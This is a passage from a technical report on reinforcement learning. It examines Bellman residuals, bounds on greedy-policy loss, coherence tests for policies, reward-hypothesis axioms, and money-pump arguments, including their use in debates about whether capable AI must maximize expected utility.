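The type of data matters as much as the method. When evaluators trained by residual minimization were tested on data with a noise level of 0.1, those with lower residuals tended to be less accurate. The correlation between residual and error was negative on all five tasks, ranging from −0.46 to −0.83.

### The case for minimizing residuals anyway

Recent theoretical work is more favorable to residual minimization as a training method. Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge, with scores moving further from the truth at each round, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) attributes this partly to the method's repeated fitting. Residual minimization has a guarantee under Bellman completeness, which requires that the network can represent the lookahead values computed from any scores it can represent. The guarantee limits the residual over the data,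 but value error depends on residuals wherever the policy goes. If the data miss part of the policy's path, the guarantee gives little assurance of accuracy.

Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, study the best-play version for evaluators that are weighted sums of fixed features. Value iteration may never converge for such evaluators, but a form of gradient descent on the squared residual always has limit points where no small change to the weights reduces the squared residual to first order. When the evaluator has a separate entry for every state and action, the only such point is the true best-play values, although descent usually reaches them more slowly than value iteration.

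Lee and Yang also show that if the features can closely approximate the true values, the scores with the smallest squared residual are close to those values too. Their distance from the true values is at most (1 + γ)√n / (1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, where n is the number of state–action pairs. With γ = 0.99 and only 100 pairs, that factor is 1,990. These results are good evidence that the method is stable, but they don't contradict the robot experiments, which concern accuracy on incomplete data.

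### How much a greedy policy can lose

Inaccurate scores don't always lead to bad decisions. An evaluator that is 100 too high everywhere still ranks every action correctly, so its greedy policy is optimal. The quality of decisions depends on how far the errors can change the choice of action, and the residual limits this directly.

Suppose that no residual is larger than e in size. We can change the problem by adding ε(s) to the reward on each visit to state s, where the residual ε(s) is the score of s minus its lookahead value. Each state's lookahead value then equals its score, so the scores satisfy the best-play Bellman equation everywhere. They are therefore the true best-play values of the altered problem, and the greedy policy is optimal in it. Van der Laan and Kallus use the same idea for a fixed policy, describing an evaluator by the reward that would make its scores correct.

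The extra payments change any policy's total by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). In the worst case, they raise the greedy policy's total by that much and lower the best policy's total by the same amount. The greedy policy comes out at least level in the altered problem, so in the real one

loss of the greedy policy ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

In the three-state example, the extra payments are +0.10 at A, +0.20 at B and −0.05 at C. The route through B now totals 0.60 and the route through C totals 0.50, so B is the right choice in the altered game. In the real game the totals are 0.30 and 0.45, so choosing B loses 0.15.

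Both routes collect the same reward at A, so it can't affect the choice between them. Leaving the starting state's reward out of the comparison tightens the bound to 2γe/(1 − γ). Lee and Yang prove a bound with this factor for evaluators that score actions. Their bound uses the square root of the summed squared residuals, which is never smaller than the largest residual.

The best-known result of this kind starts from value error instead. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. They proved that if every score is within η of the true best-play value, the greedy policy loses at most 2γη/(1 − γ). Computing η requires the true values, so they replaced it with its upper bound, e/(1 − γ), which gives a limit on the loss that divides by 1 − γ twice. With γ = 0.99 and residuals of up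 to 0.01, that limit is 198, while the direct argument gives 1.98. For tighter bounds based on the residual, Singh and Yee refer readers to a 1993 technical report by Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird, who also wrote *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994).

### How loose the bound is

A simple case reaches the direct bound. A player chooses between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever. One room gives a reward of 0 per step and the other gives 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the rooms are worth 0 and 2. Suppose the evaluator scores both at 1. The residuals are only +0.01 and −0.01, because each score is compared mostly with itself one step later. Since the scores are tied, the player may pick the worthless room, losing 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. No better bound in terms of e is possible without further assumptions.

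In most problems the loss is smaller than the bound, because reaching it requires the residuals to have their maximum size at every step, with one sign along the greedy path and the opposite sign along the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Singh and Yee bound, which multiplies the value error by 198 at γ = 0.99, as "pessimistic but finite". In an undiscounted game with 80 decisions and residuals of up to 0.01, the residual bound allows a loss of 1.58. This guarantees nothing, because it is more than the difference between a certain win and a certain loss.

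One improvement uses the spread of the residuals instead of their size. *Compressing Value Predictions for Learning-Augmented Metrical Task Systems* (2026) studies systems that move between states to serve a series of tasks, where both moves and tasks have costs. The excess cost of greedy choices is at most the sum, over all steps, of the highest residual minus the lowest at that step. A residual that is equal at all states therefore adds nothing to the bound. In the three-state example, A is the only state at the first step, so the spread there is zero. The residuals at B and C differ by 0.25 at the second step, so the bound is 0.25. The actual loss is 0.15, and the bound based on the largest residual is 0.40.

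The same work finds that using residuals can waste information about value errors. Each value error enters two residuals, once through the state's own score and once through the lookahead from the step before. Analyzing the errors directly counts each one only once, but this direct analysis helps only when the value errors can be estimated, which is usually difficult.

Some problems have a much better guarantee. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) studies tasks with continuous states and actions in which small disturbances have limited effects later on. If the scores are already close enough to the true values, the greedy policy's loss is at most proportional to the square of the residual, so cutting the residual by a factor of ten cuts the bound by a factor of a hundred. A smooth curve is nearly flat around its maximum, and in the same way, an action slightly off the best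 one loses very little value. This can apply to steering a robot arm, but not to choosing a chess move, because chess moves are discrete and can't be varied by small amounts.

A policy can lose very little discounted reward and still fail completely. Singh and Yee warn that this can happen in tasks whose only objective is to reach a goal. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth about 0.002 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

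All the bounds on greedy choices so far use the residual at every relevant state. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, examined what happens when training uses an average over sampled states instead. They searched directly over policies and computed the residual from each policy's true values. This residual measures how much the player could gain by making one better move and then returning to the policy. In the three-state example, a player whose policy goes from A to B could gain 0.15 at A but nothing at B or C, where there is only one move. The policy's average residual would therefore be zero on a sample containing only B and C.

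"Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?" bounds how far a policy's return falls short of the optimal policy's. The bound is the average residual multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the sample includes it. The factor is infinite if the sample leaves out a state that the optimal policy visits. The paper also compares minimizing the average residual with maximizing the average return on randomly generated decision problems with γ = 0.99. Minimizing the residual worked well only when the sampled states closely matched those the optimal policy visits, while maximizing the return worked well with any sample. Both methods used exact gradients, so sampling noise couldn't explain the difference. Matching the sample to the optimal policy is hard in practice, since finding that policy is the purpose of training.

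## When inconsistent values mean inconsistent preferences

Scores also work as preferences, because a player who acts on them moves to the state with the higher score. These preferences can remain consistent despite a large residual, and even a tiny residual can make them conflict.

### When lookahead reverses a ranking

Suppose a player can move to either of two states, x or y, and the evaluator scores x higher. The player can compare the two scores directly, or look one step further and compare the lookahead values. The lookahead value of x is its score minus its residual, V(x) − ε(x), and the same goes for y. Lookahead therefore puts y ahead of x exactly when

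ε(x) − ε(y) > V(x) − V(y)

In words, the difference of the residuals must exceed the difference of the scores.

In the three-state example, B and C have scores of 0.50 and 0.40 and residuals of +0.20 and −0.05. Because the residuals differ by 0.25 and the scores by 0.10, B ranks above C on a direct comparison but below it on lookahead, where their values are 0.30 and 0.45. The player chooses at A, but A's residual plays no part in this reversal, since changing A's score would change that residual without changing either ranking.

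Equal residuals never change a ranking, however large they are. If every state scores 0.30 above its lookahead value, ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by lookahead value. But two options with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 and residuals of +0.01 and −0.01 have lookahead values of 0.49 and 0.50, so their order reverses. When no residual is larger than e in magnitude, only options whose scores are less than 2e apart can change places.

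The size of the residuals also depends on the scale of the scores. In a game where only the ending counts, dividing every score by ten divides every residual by ten and changes no decision, so the average residual is a poor measure of how much an evaluator's preferences conflict. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in Leela Chess Zero by testing it on forced moves. Because a forced move is the only legal move, the test can't show how often lookahead would change the engine's choice, but counting reversed pairs would.

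If the game also involves no chance, consistency depends only on the order of the scores. The Bellman equation then requires each score to equal the highest score among the next states, and this remains true under any transformation that preserves the order. With chance, the spacing between scores matters too. A coin flip between a win scored 1 and a loss scored 0 should score 0.5. Squaring all three scores keeps their order but lowers the coin flip's score to 0.25, while the average of the two outcomes is still 0.5. With chance, only shifting all the scores by the same amount or multiplying them by the same positive number always preserves consistency.

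### Whether the choices serve any goal

A reversal shows that two ways of using the same scores conflict. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* examines a further question, whether a player who acts on the scores is pursuing any goal at all. It does so for final-state values, which are goals that depend only on how things end. Such a goal enters the calculation only at the last step. The rule for every earlier step is the same whatever the endings are worth, so we can test the scores without knowing what they are supposed to maximize.

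A system acting on scores that fail this test can still choose the actions that maximize a goal over final states. If we add 0.10 to every turn-five score of a perfectly consistent evaluator for a ten-turn game, residuals appear at turns four and five. But a player choosing a move at turn four compares scores that have all gone up by the same amount, so it still plays perfectly. Wentworth's conclusion that such a system doesn't maximize any final-state goal is therefore too strong if we judge the system by its actions. The failed test proves that the scores are not the best-play values for any final-state goal, but we would need evidence from the actions to prove that they serve no such goal.

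A single action is very weak evidence of inconsistent preferences. In the three-state game, the greedy player goes to B, but so would someone who preferred B's ending. We can detect the inconsistency only because the evaluator also scores the endings, and scores C's higher. When all we have is a policy, we need to see several choices involving the same outcomes.

Wentworth gives a standard example in which an agent always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, even though it could keep what it has. If each choice reflects a strictly higher value, then the carrot is worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible.

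Whether any values fit the three swaps depends on how we treat ties. If an agent must choose at random between options of equal value, an agent that never randomizes has no ties, and no values fit the swaps. If an agent may break ties however it likes, the swaps fit equal values for all three foods. Under this looser rule, every policy fits the trivial goal of valuing everything equally, so we have to ask whether a policy fits any other goal.

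### A theorem about policies with no goal

A small theorem shows that, in a simple setting, some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. In this setting, the environment is deterministic and runs for a fixed number of steps. The agent observes the full state, its policy can depend on the time step, and it is rewarded only for the final state.

For example, suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, and its policy is to always stay where it is. If the policy is optimal, each state must be worth at least as much as every other, because an agent that starts there also ends there when it could have ended anywhere. All the states must therefore be worth the same.

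The general proof assumes that a policy is optimal for some final-state values and works out what its choices imply:

1. Working backward from the end, we give each state at each time the highest final value reachable from it. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest such value.
2. Suppose the policy moves to state P when it could have moved to Q. Then P is worth at least as much as Q.
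3. From P the policy goes on to some final state p, and from Q it would go on to some final state q. An optimal policy achieves the full value of any state it starts from, so P is worth exactly what p is worth, and Q what q is worth. Therefore p is worth at least as much as q.
4. Every choice at every state and time gives an inequality of this kind. If another choice gives the opposite inequality, p and q must be worth the same. A longer loop, like the one through cookie, carrot and pizza, forces everything in it to be equal.
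5. If such loops connect all the final states, only uniform values are left.

The converse also holds. If the loops don't connect all the final states, we can divide those states into two or more groups, each made up of states that loops force to have equal value. The inequalities between groups contain no loops, so we can number the groups from lowest to highest in an order that satisfies every inequality. With those numbers as final values, no single change to the policy improves it, and in a game of fixed length that makes it optimal. So a policy has no goal except the trivial one exactly when its choices create loops that connect all the final states.

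The comparison is always between endings, so an agent may move from P to Q at one time and from Q to P at another without conflict. The proof also doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent with a series of trades.

Real agents are never exactly optimal, but the argument still holds approximately when their losses are small. If the policy always gets within e of the best achievable value, each inequality weakens by e, so a direct conflict between p and q means that their values differ by at most e. The bound is much weaker for long loops. If values range from 0 to 1 and each choice in a loop of 100 endings may lose 0.01, the best and worst endings can differ by 0.99, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

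### The free-reward objection

The main objection to all such tests is that any behaviour maximizes some reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give the simplest construction in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Any fixed policy that picks one action per state is optimal if the reward is +1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other.

The same trick works for any set of scores. We choose the reward for each action to be

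r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Adding γE[V(s′)] to this reward gives V(s), so every action's lookahead value equals the state's score and every residual is zero. In the three-state game, the rewards would be 0.10 for moving from A to B, 0.20 for A to C, 0.20 for B to its ending and −0.05 for C to its ending. With these rewards, the scores that seemed to conflict are exactly right. Moving to B and moving to C are equally good at A, and lowering the reward for moving to C makes B the only best move without changing any score.

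*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) proves a version of this for an agent's best plans. For every discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function makes the utilities of those plans satisfy the best-play Bellman equation. The proof of the bound on a greedy policy's loss changed the rewards in a similar way.

The algebra is right, so we have to restrict the claim. A residual is evidence of conflict only when something other than the scores fixes the rewards. In chess, the rules fix them at zero until the game ends. In other cases, engineers fix them by writing a reward function before training. Wentworth accepts that any value function can be explained if we are free to choose the reward at each step, and argues that coherence is interesting only for long-range goals, where an agent acts now for the sake of something much later. Even if rewards are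 zero only in some region of the environment, we can run the test there by treating the exits from that region as endings.

This reply makes the test meaningful, but it also limits what a failure shows. A reader's comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes someone who wants to get out of debt and also to act with honour at every step. That person may fail a test based only on final outcomes even though their preferences aren't confused. The failure shows that no final-state goal explains everything they do, which is expected because they also care about how they act along the way.

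### Trees, chance and hidden information

The theorem requires choices that affect the same endings, which some environments don't provide. Another comment on Wentworth's post describes tree-shaped environments, where an agent can never return to a state and can reach each state by only one path. Any policy passes the theorem's test in such an environment, because we can value each ending by the greatest number of steps before it from which the policy would reach it. The branch the policy takes at each fork then leads to a more valuable ending than any branch it rejects, so the policy satisfies even the strict rule about ties.

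A language model's state is usually defined as the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). Only one sequence of actions leads to any given text, so every language model counts as coherent under this definition. One could treat texts with the same meaning as a single state, but whether a model counted as coherent would then depend on which texts the tester grouped together.

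The objection invalidates the test for policies but not for evaluators. The three-state game is a tree, yet its scores violate the Bellman equation at all three states. An evaluator assigns a number to every state, and those numbers can be inconsistent with each other even if no two paths meet.

Chance is easier to handle for evaluators than for policies. When we know the probabilities, we can compare a state's score with the probability-weighted average score of the possible next states. When we don't, we can check whether any probabilities would make the scores consistent. If a state scores 0.60 and every possible next state scores 0.50 or less, no probabilities would, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it.

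Hidden information is a more serious problem because it breaks the first step of the proof. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't assign each state a value and pick the best. It may choose an action to learn something, or to leave itself a reminder. An observer can also mistake choices based on what the agent knows for inconsistent ones. Someone who takes an umbrella only on some mornings seems to have conflicting preferences if we record that they are standing at the door but not the forecast they saw. We can restore a Bellman equation by replacing the state with the agent's beliefs about it, but then we have to know what the agent believes.

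### Measuring the coherence of a policy

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) measures how easily a policy arises from pursuing rewards. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to draw a random reward function and then pick at random from the policies that are optimal for it. The other is to pick an action at random in each state. A policy's coherence is the probability of getting it the first way divided by the probability of getting it the second way.

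These probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible policies, about a million with 10 states and 4 actions. So the researchers train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy, using equal numbers of policies from each method. If the classifier assigns probability p to the reward-based method, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). For example, a policy with p = 0.8 has a coherence of 4.

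They also tried sparse rewards, which are zero on a random share of transitions, as a rough stand-in for simple goals. In 10,000 random deterministic environments where an agent could always stay put, the most useful feature for classifying policies was how often they stayed put. Random policies did this more, while policies optimal for some reward passed through states with more exits. However, the classifiers couldn't tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on rewards everywhere, which is the distinction closest to Wentworth's between distant and immediate goals. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, which left few differences for the classifier to detect.

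A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), comes closer to the final-state setting. It uses Taxi, a small simulated world in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. It trained 50 policies with random rewards only at terminal states and 50 with random rewards on every transition, and the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers also rated other policies roughly as expected. For example, they gave a good policy a lower rating after 70 to 80 of its actions were changed so that it got stuck in loops.

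The ratings were less reliable for policies trained much longer than the classifier's own examples, which had trained for only 1,000 episodes. When policies were trained on the game's normal reward, their ratings rose until about 10,000 episodes and then began to fall. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize briefly trained policies, and there is no independent measure of coherence to check its ratings against.

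In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera develop the same approach, asking how close a policy is to optimal for many sparse reward functions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a measure relative to a known utility function or a chosen class of them. Choosing the class in advance is another way to answer the free-reward objection, because it limits which goals can explain the behaviour, but the result then depends on the class.

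### Sensible preferences that fail the test

Even with fixed rewards, a residual may come from the form of the Bellman equation. The usual equation applies one discount factor to all states and actions, and Pitis shows that reasonable preferences can violate this assumption.

In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, low, middle or high. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table lists the utilities he assigns to seven plans, next to the values of the same plans in a three-state process with a discount factor of 0.9.

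| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |

The first five utilities determine all the rewards. The plan that waits one step in the middle is worth 70, and the plan that remains after that step is worth 80, so the reward for waiting is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path, the reward for waiting one step is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards have discounted totals of −20 and −30. The process therefore ranks staying in the middle above staying high, but the assigned utilities reverse that order by a wide margin.

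No other discount factor below 1 helps. The two waiting rewards are 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, and the first is larger by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, the discounted differences always add up to 10 points in favour of the middle path.

The assigned utilities don't look irrational, and they fit a Bellman equation if the discount can vary. In one solution, waiting on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, waiting in the middle has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and the discount stays at 0.9 for everything else. Staying high is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step before jumping down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

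Someone who assumed a discount of 0.9 throughout would find a residual of 8 for staying high forever and 2 for staying in the middle forever, and might wrongly conclude that the preferences were inconsistent. This can't happen if the evaluator scores only the best plan from each path, because those plans are worth 100, 80 and 70, and a fixed discount fits all three. The error can arise when the evaluator also scores inferior plans, which matter to any agent that can't reliably find the best one.

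### The axioms behind the equation

Pitis also works out which preferences do lead to a Bellman equation. The preferences are over prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a plan for what to do from there. Four of his seven axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which shows when preferences over uncertain outcomes amount to ranking them by average utility. The most important addition is dynamic consistency. If an agent prefers one plan to another for what to do after an action, it must still prefer that plan once it has taken the action.

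The equation then follows in a few lines. Fix a state and an action. The agent's utilities before the action rank the possible later plans in some order, including plans that involve chance. By dynamic consistency, the average utilities after the action rank them in the same order. Two utility functions that agree on every such ranking can differ only by a shift and a positive scale factor, so

utility now = shift + scale × average utility at the next state

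The shift is the reward and the scale factor is the discount, and both can depend on the state and action. A discount can exceed 1, as long as the effect of distant events eventually fades. For example, if half the time an agent trying to stay on the high path falls to the middle, a discount of 1.2 on the high path still gives the plan a finite utility of 182.5.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Their target is a well-known conjecture by Richard Sutton that all goals amount to maximizing a sum of rewards. They prove exactly when this holds, with a formal version in the proof assistant Lean. Again, four axioms come from expected utility theory:

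- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option is between two others in preference, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it is.

Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same experience t before two different histories may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but this factor can't depend on the histories. Suppose γ(t) is 1, a coin decides which of two histories an agent will have, and t must come before one of them. The agent then doesn't care which one t delays.

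Together, the five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u over histories such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher average utility and

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive the Bellman equation for a single course of events, we compare the history h with an empty history, whose utility we set to zero. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference between their utilities by γ(t). We call the utility of t alone r(t), so u(t followed by h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h).

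Without the fifth axiom, the other four still allow a reward at every step, equal to the change in utility when the latest event joins the history. But this reward can depend on the whole history, so it is the free-reward construction again. The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest event alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from slightly different axioms. Preferences that don't depend on the past generally need a multiplier as well as a reward, and a plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy additivity.

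Some familiar goals break these axioms. Suppose a company wants the highest average profit while keeping its expected number of accidents at or below 1. Plan X earns 10 with 2 expected accidents, and plan Y earns 5 with 1, so the company chooses Y. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or does nothing, which earns 0 and causes no accidents. Choosing X then earns 5 on average with 1 expected accident, and choosing Y earns 2.5 with 0.5. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers X, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

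Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 units of reward for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but it requires remembering the first reward. They trace this problem to the fifth axiom, and adding the first reward to the state fixes it. In such a case, a residual may mean that the evaluator's inputs leave out something the goal depends on.

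Completeness is harder to repair. Someone may have no view on how to weigh justice against mercy. This differs from indifference, because if they were indifferent, a small improvement on either side would settle the choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a reward rules out such incomparable outcomes. An evaluator that gives every state a single number ranks every pair of states, so even if its Bellman residuals are zero everywhere, that can't show that the people whose goal it represents would have ranked every pair.

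## Comparison with money pumps and sure losses

Philosophers and economists often test whether an agent's preferences are coherent by asking whether a trader could take the agent's money without risk. In a money pump, the trader offers a series of swaps, and in a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Both tests, like the Bellman residual, can expose a fault even when nobody knows the right answer. But an evaluator with large residuals can still pass the classic money pump test every time.

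### The classic pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences are cyclic, because the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

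Suppose the drinker starts with a one-lump cup. A trader offers to swap it for a three-lump cup, then that for a two-lump cup, and finally that and a small fee for a one-lump cup. The drinker prefers each new cup to the one before, so accepts all three swaps and ends up with the original cup and less money. The argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would pay at least a tiny amount to get it.

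Gustafsson adds that a money pump counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows all the offers in advance. A trader who knows more than the agent can profit even when the agent's preferences are sensible.

An agent that always uses an evaluator's scores in the same way can't have circular preferences at a single moment. A swap from state x to state y is worth V(y) − V(x), and these differences add up to zero around any loop. With the scores from the three-state example, the agent would pay up to 0.10 to start from B instead of C, and up to another 0.10 to start from A instead of B. It would demand at least 0.20 to go back to C, so the trader gains nothing. This would be true even if the scores were random numbers, and it is also true of an agent that uses only lookahead values.

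### How a trader can collect the residual

A trader can profit from an agent that sometimes uses direct scores and sometimes uses lookahead. The calculations below are original to this report.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the player wins from A. An agent relying on the direct score will pay 0.60 for it. If the agent then looks one step ahead, it values the ticket at 0.50 and will sell it back at that price. It has then lost 0.10, the residual at A, whatever happens in the game. When the residual is negative, the trader reverses the order. At C, the agent sells a ticket at its direct score of 0.40 and buys it back at its lookahead value of 0.45, losing 0.05.

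Swaps also work, without any tickets. Using direct scores, the agent pays up to 0.10 to move from C to B. Using lookahead values, which are 0.30 for B and 0.45 for C, it pays up to 0.15 to move back. It has paid 0.25 to end up where it started. If L is the lookahead value, the general formula is

[V(x) − V(y)] + [L(y) − L(x)] = ε(x) − ε(y)

so the total is the difference between the two residuals, here 0.20 − (−0.05).

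The trader can profit even when lookahead doesn't reverse the agent's ranking. If B's lookahead value were 0.46, B would rank above C by either method. The agent would still pay 0.10 to move from C to B and accept 0.01 to move back, losing 0.09. The trader gains nothing from swaps only when the residuals are equal. An evaluator that scores every option 0.30 above its lookahead value still loses 0.30 on every ticket, though it loses nothing on swaps.

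These results assume that the scores are probabilities of winning and that the agent is risk-neutral, so it values a ticket at exactly that probability. They also assume that the agent accepts any price at least as good as its current valuation, without comparing that price with what it paid before. The most demanding assumption is that the trader can choose which valuation the agent uses, perhaps by giving it more or less time to think.

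A patient trader can profit with less control, without knowing which valuation the agent is using. Suppose the trader always offers to sell tickets on A at 0.59 and buy them at 0.51. The agent buys only when it is using the direct score and sells only when it is looking ahead. Once it has done both, the trader has earned 0.08.

Even an agent that uses only direct scores can lose money as the game goes on. It buys a ticket for 0.60 at A, moves to B, and sells the ticket there for 0.50, losing 0.10. If it instead holds the ticket until the game ends, the ticket is worth 0.30 and the agent loses 0.30, the sum of the residuals along the path. Nobody has to choose a valuation here, because playing the move reveals the next score.

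When the outcome depends on chance, the residual gives only the average loss, but a side bet can make the loss certain. Suppose a state with a score of 0.60 leads with equal odds to a certain win or a certain loss. The agent pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it wins the game and nothing if it loses. It then accepts a fair bet in which it pays 0.50 if it wins the game and receives 0.50 if it loses. Either way, it loses 0.10 overall.

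### What foresight can prevent

Someone who knows all the offers in advance can work backward from the last one. In the coffee example, the drinker would accept the final swap, since a one-lump cup is worth the fee. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave the drinker with a one-lump cup minus the fee, which is worse than keeping three lumps, so the drinker would refuse it. The first swap then leads to a three-lump cup at no cost, so the drinker accepts it, refuses the second, and loses nothing.

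This defence persuaded many philosophers that foresight protects agents with circular preferences. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz showed that the defence fails against a persistent trader, who makes three offers in all, charges a fee for each swap, and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The drinker prefers each cup to the one before it in the circle, even after the fee, and so accepts whatever is offered in the last round. In the second round, the drinker knows that one more swap will follow either way, so accepting now means finishing one step further around the circle than refusing. The drinker prefers that outcome and accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the drinker pays three fees to get the original cup back.

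A weakness of this kind of backward reasoning is that the drinker has to trust that they would choose rationally later, even after an earlier irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) explains that the problem disappears if every move the reasoning recommends ends the trading.

In Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump", which also appears in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the trader first offers to let the drinker pay a fee, keep the one-lump cup and stop. A drinker who refuses can swap for a two-lump cup and stop. A drinker who refuses again can swap for a three-lump cup. The drinker would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping one lump for a fee and getting two lumps, so the drinker pays at once. The drinker could have kept the cup for free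 by refusing all three offers.

Foresight can do more for an evaluator without circular preferences. Before paying 0.60 for a ticket on A, the agent can predict that it will later sell the ticket for 0.50 and offer only that much now. Working back from the endings gives 0.45 and changes the move from B to C. These calculations are the same as one and two rounds of Bellman backups, respectively, so foresight protects this agent by removing its residuals.

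It works only if the agent accepts its later valuation as the better one. Rabinowicz examines the opposite case through the principle of Reflection, which requires people to trust their future probabilities. If someone supposes that they will give a claim a probability of one half tomorrow, they should give it one half today under that supposition. The principle implies that today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, which is the Bellman equation for a forecast with no rewards.

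In his example, an agent thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its probability for a claim will be 1/2 tomorrow, but believes the right probability in that case would be 3/4. A bookmaker sells it two bets. One costs 1 and pays 5 if its probability does become 1/2. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if its probability doesn't become 1/2. If its probability does become 1/2, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for 10. Every price is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time, yet the agent always loses 1. Either it loses the first bet and gets a refund on the second, or it gains 4 on the first and loses 5 on the second.

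Foresight doesn't help if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whether or not the agent bets today. The agent expects to accept that offer and can't stop itself, so refusing today's bets saves it no money. With a tiny bonus on each bet, it accepts them all, knowing it will lose. The same happens with the ticket on A if the agent trusts its direct score but expects to use lookahead later.

Rabinowicz doesn't think that such losses prove an agent irrational. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to trust their future beliefs. He compares an agent that changes over time to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can swap x for y with her, y for z with him, and z for x with her, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has circular preferences. An agent with two valuations is in much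 the same position. Using one valuation for every trade at a given moment would prevent the losses caused by switching between them, but it wouldn't make either valuation more accurate.

### Whether capable agents must be coherent

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to argue that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. They claim that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none, and that capable systems won't do this. Supporters often say that "coherence theorems" prove the first claim.

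The theorems usually cited to show that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies don't prove it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from axioms, and a similar theorem by Leonard Savage derives probabilities from preferences, but neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

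Money-pump arguments are meant to close this gap, but they need assumptions of their own. Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to or subtracted from one of them. They might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. This is a dominated strategy, because they could have kept the egg and the dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule never makes them act against a preference, provided that they know the offers in advance, can reason backward, and have transitive strict preferences (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C).

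Gustafsson's arguments rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The principle excludes this rule because it makes options the agent has already given up irrelevant. It may be correct about rationality, but AI systems need not follow it, since an engineer could easily build one that remembers the options it has turned down.

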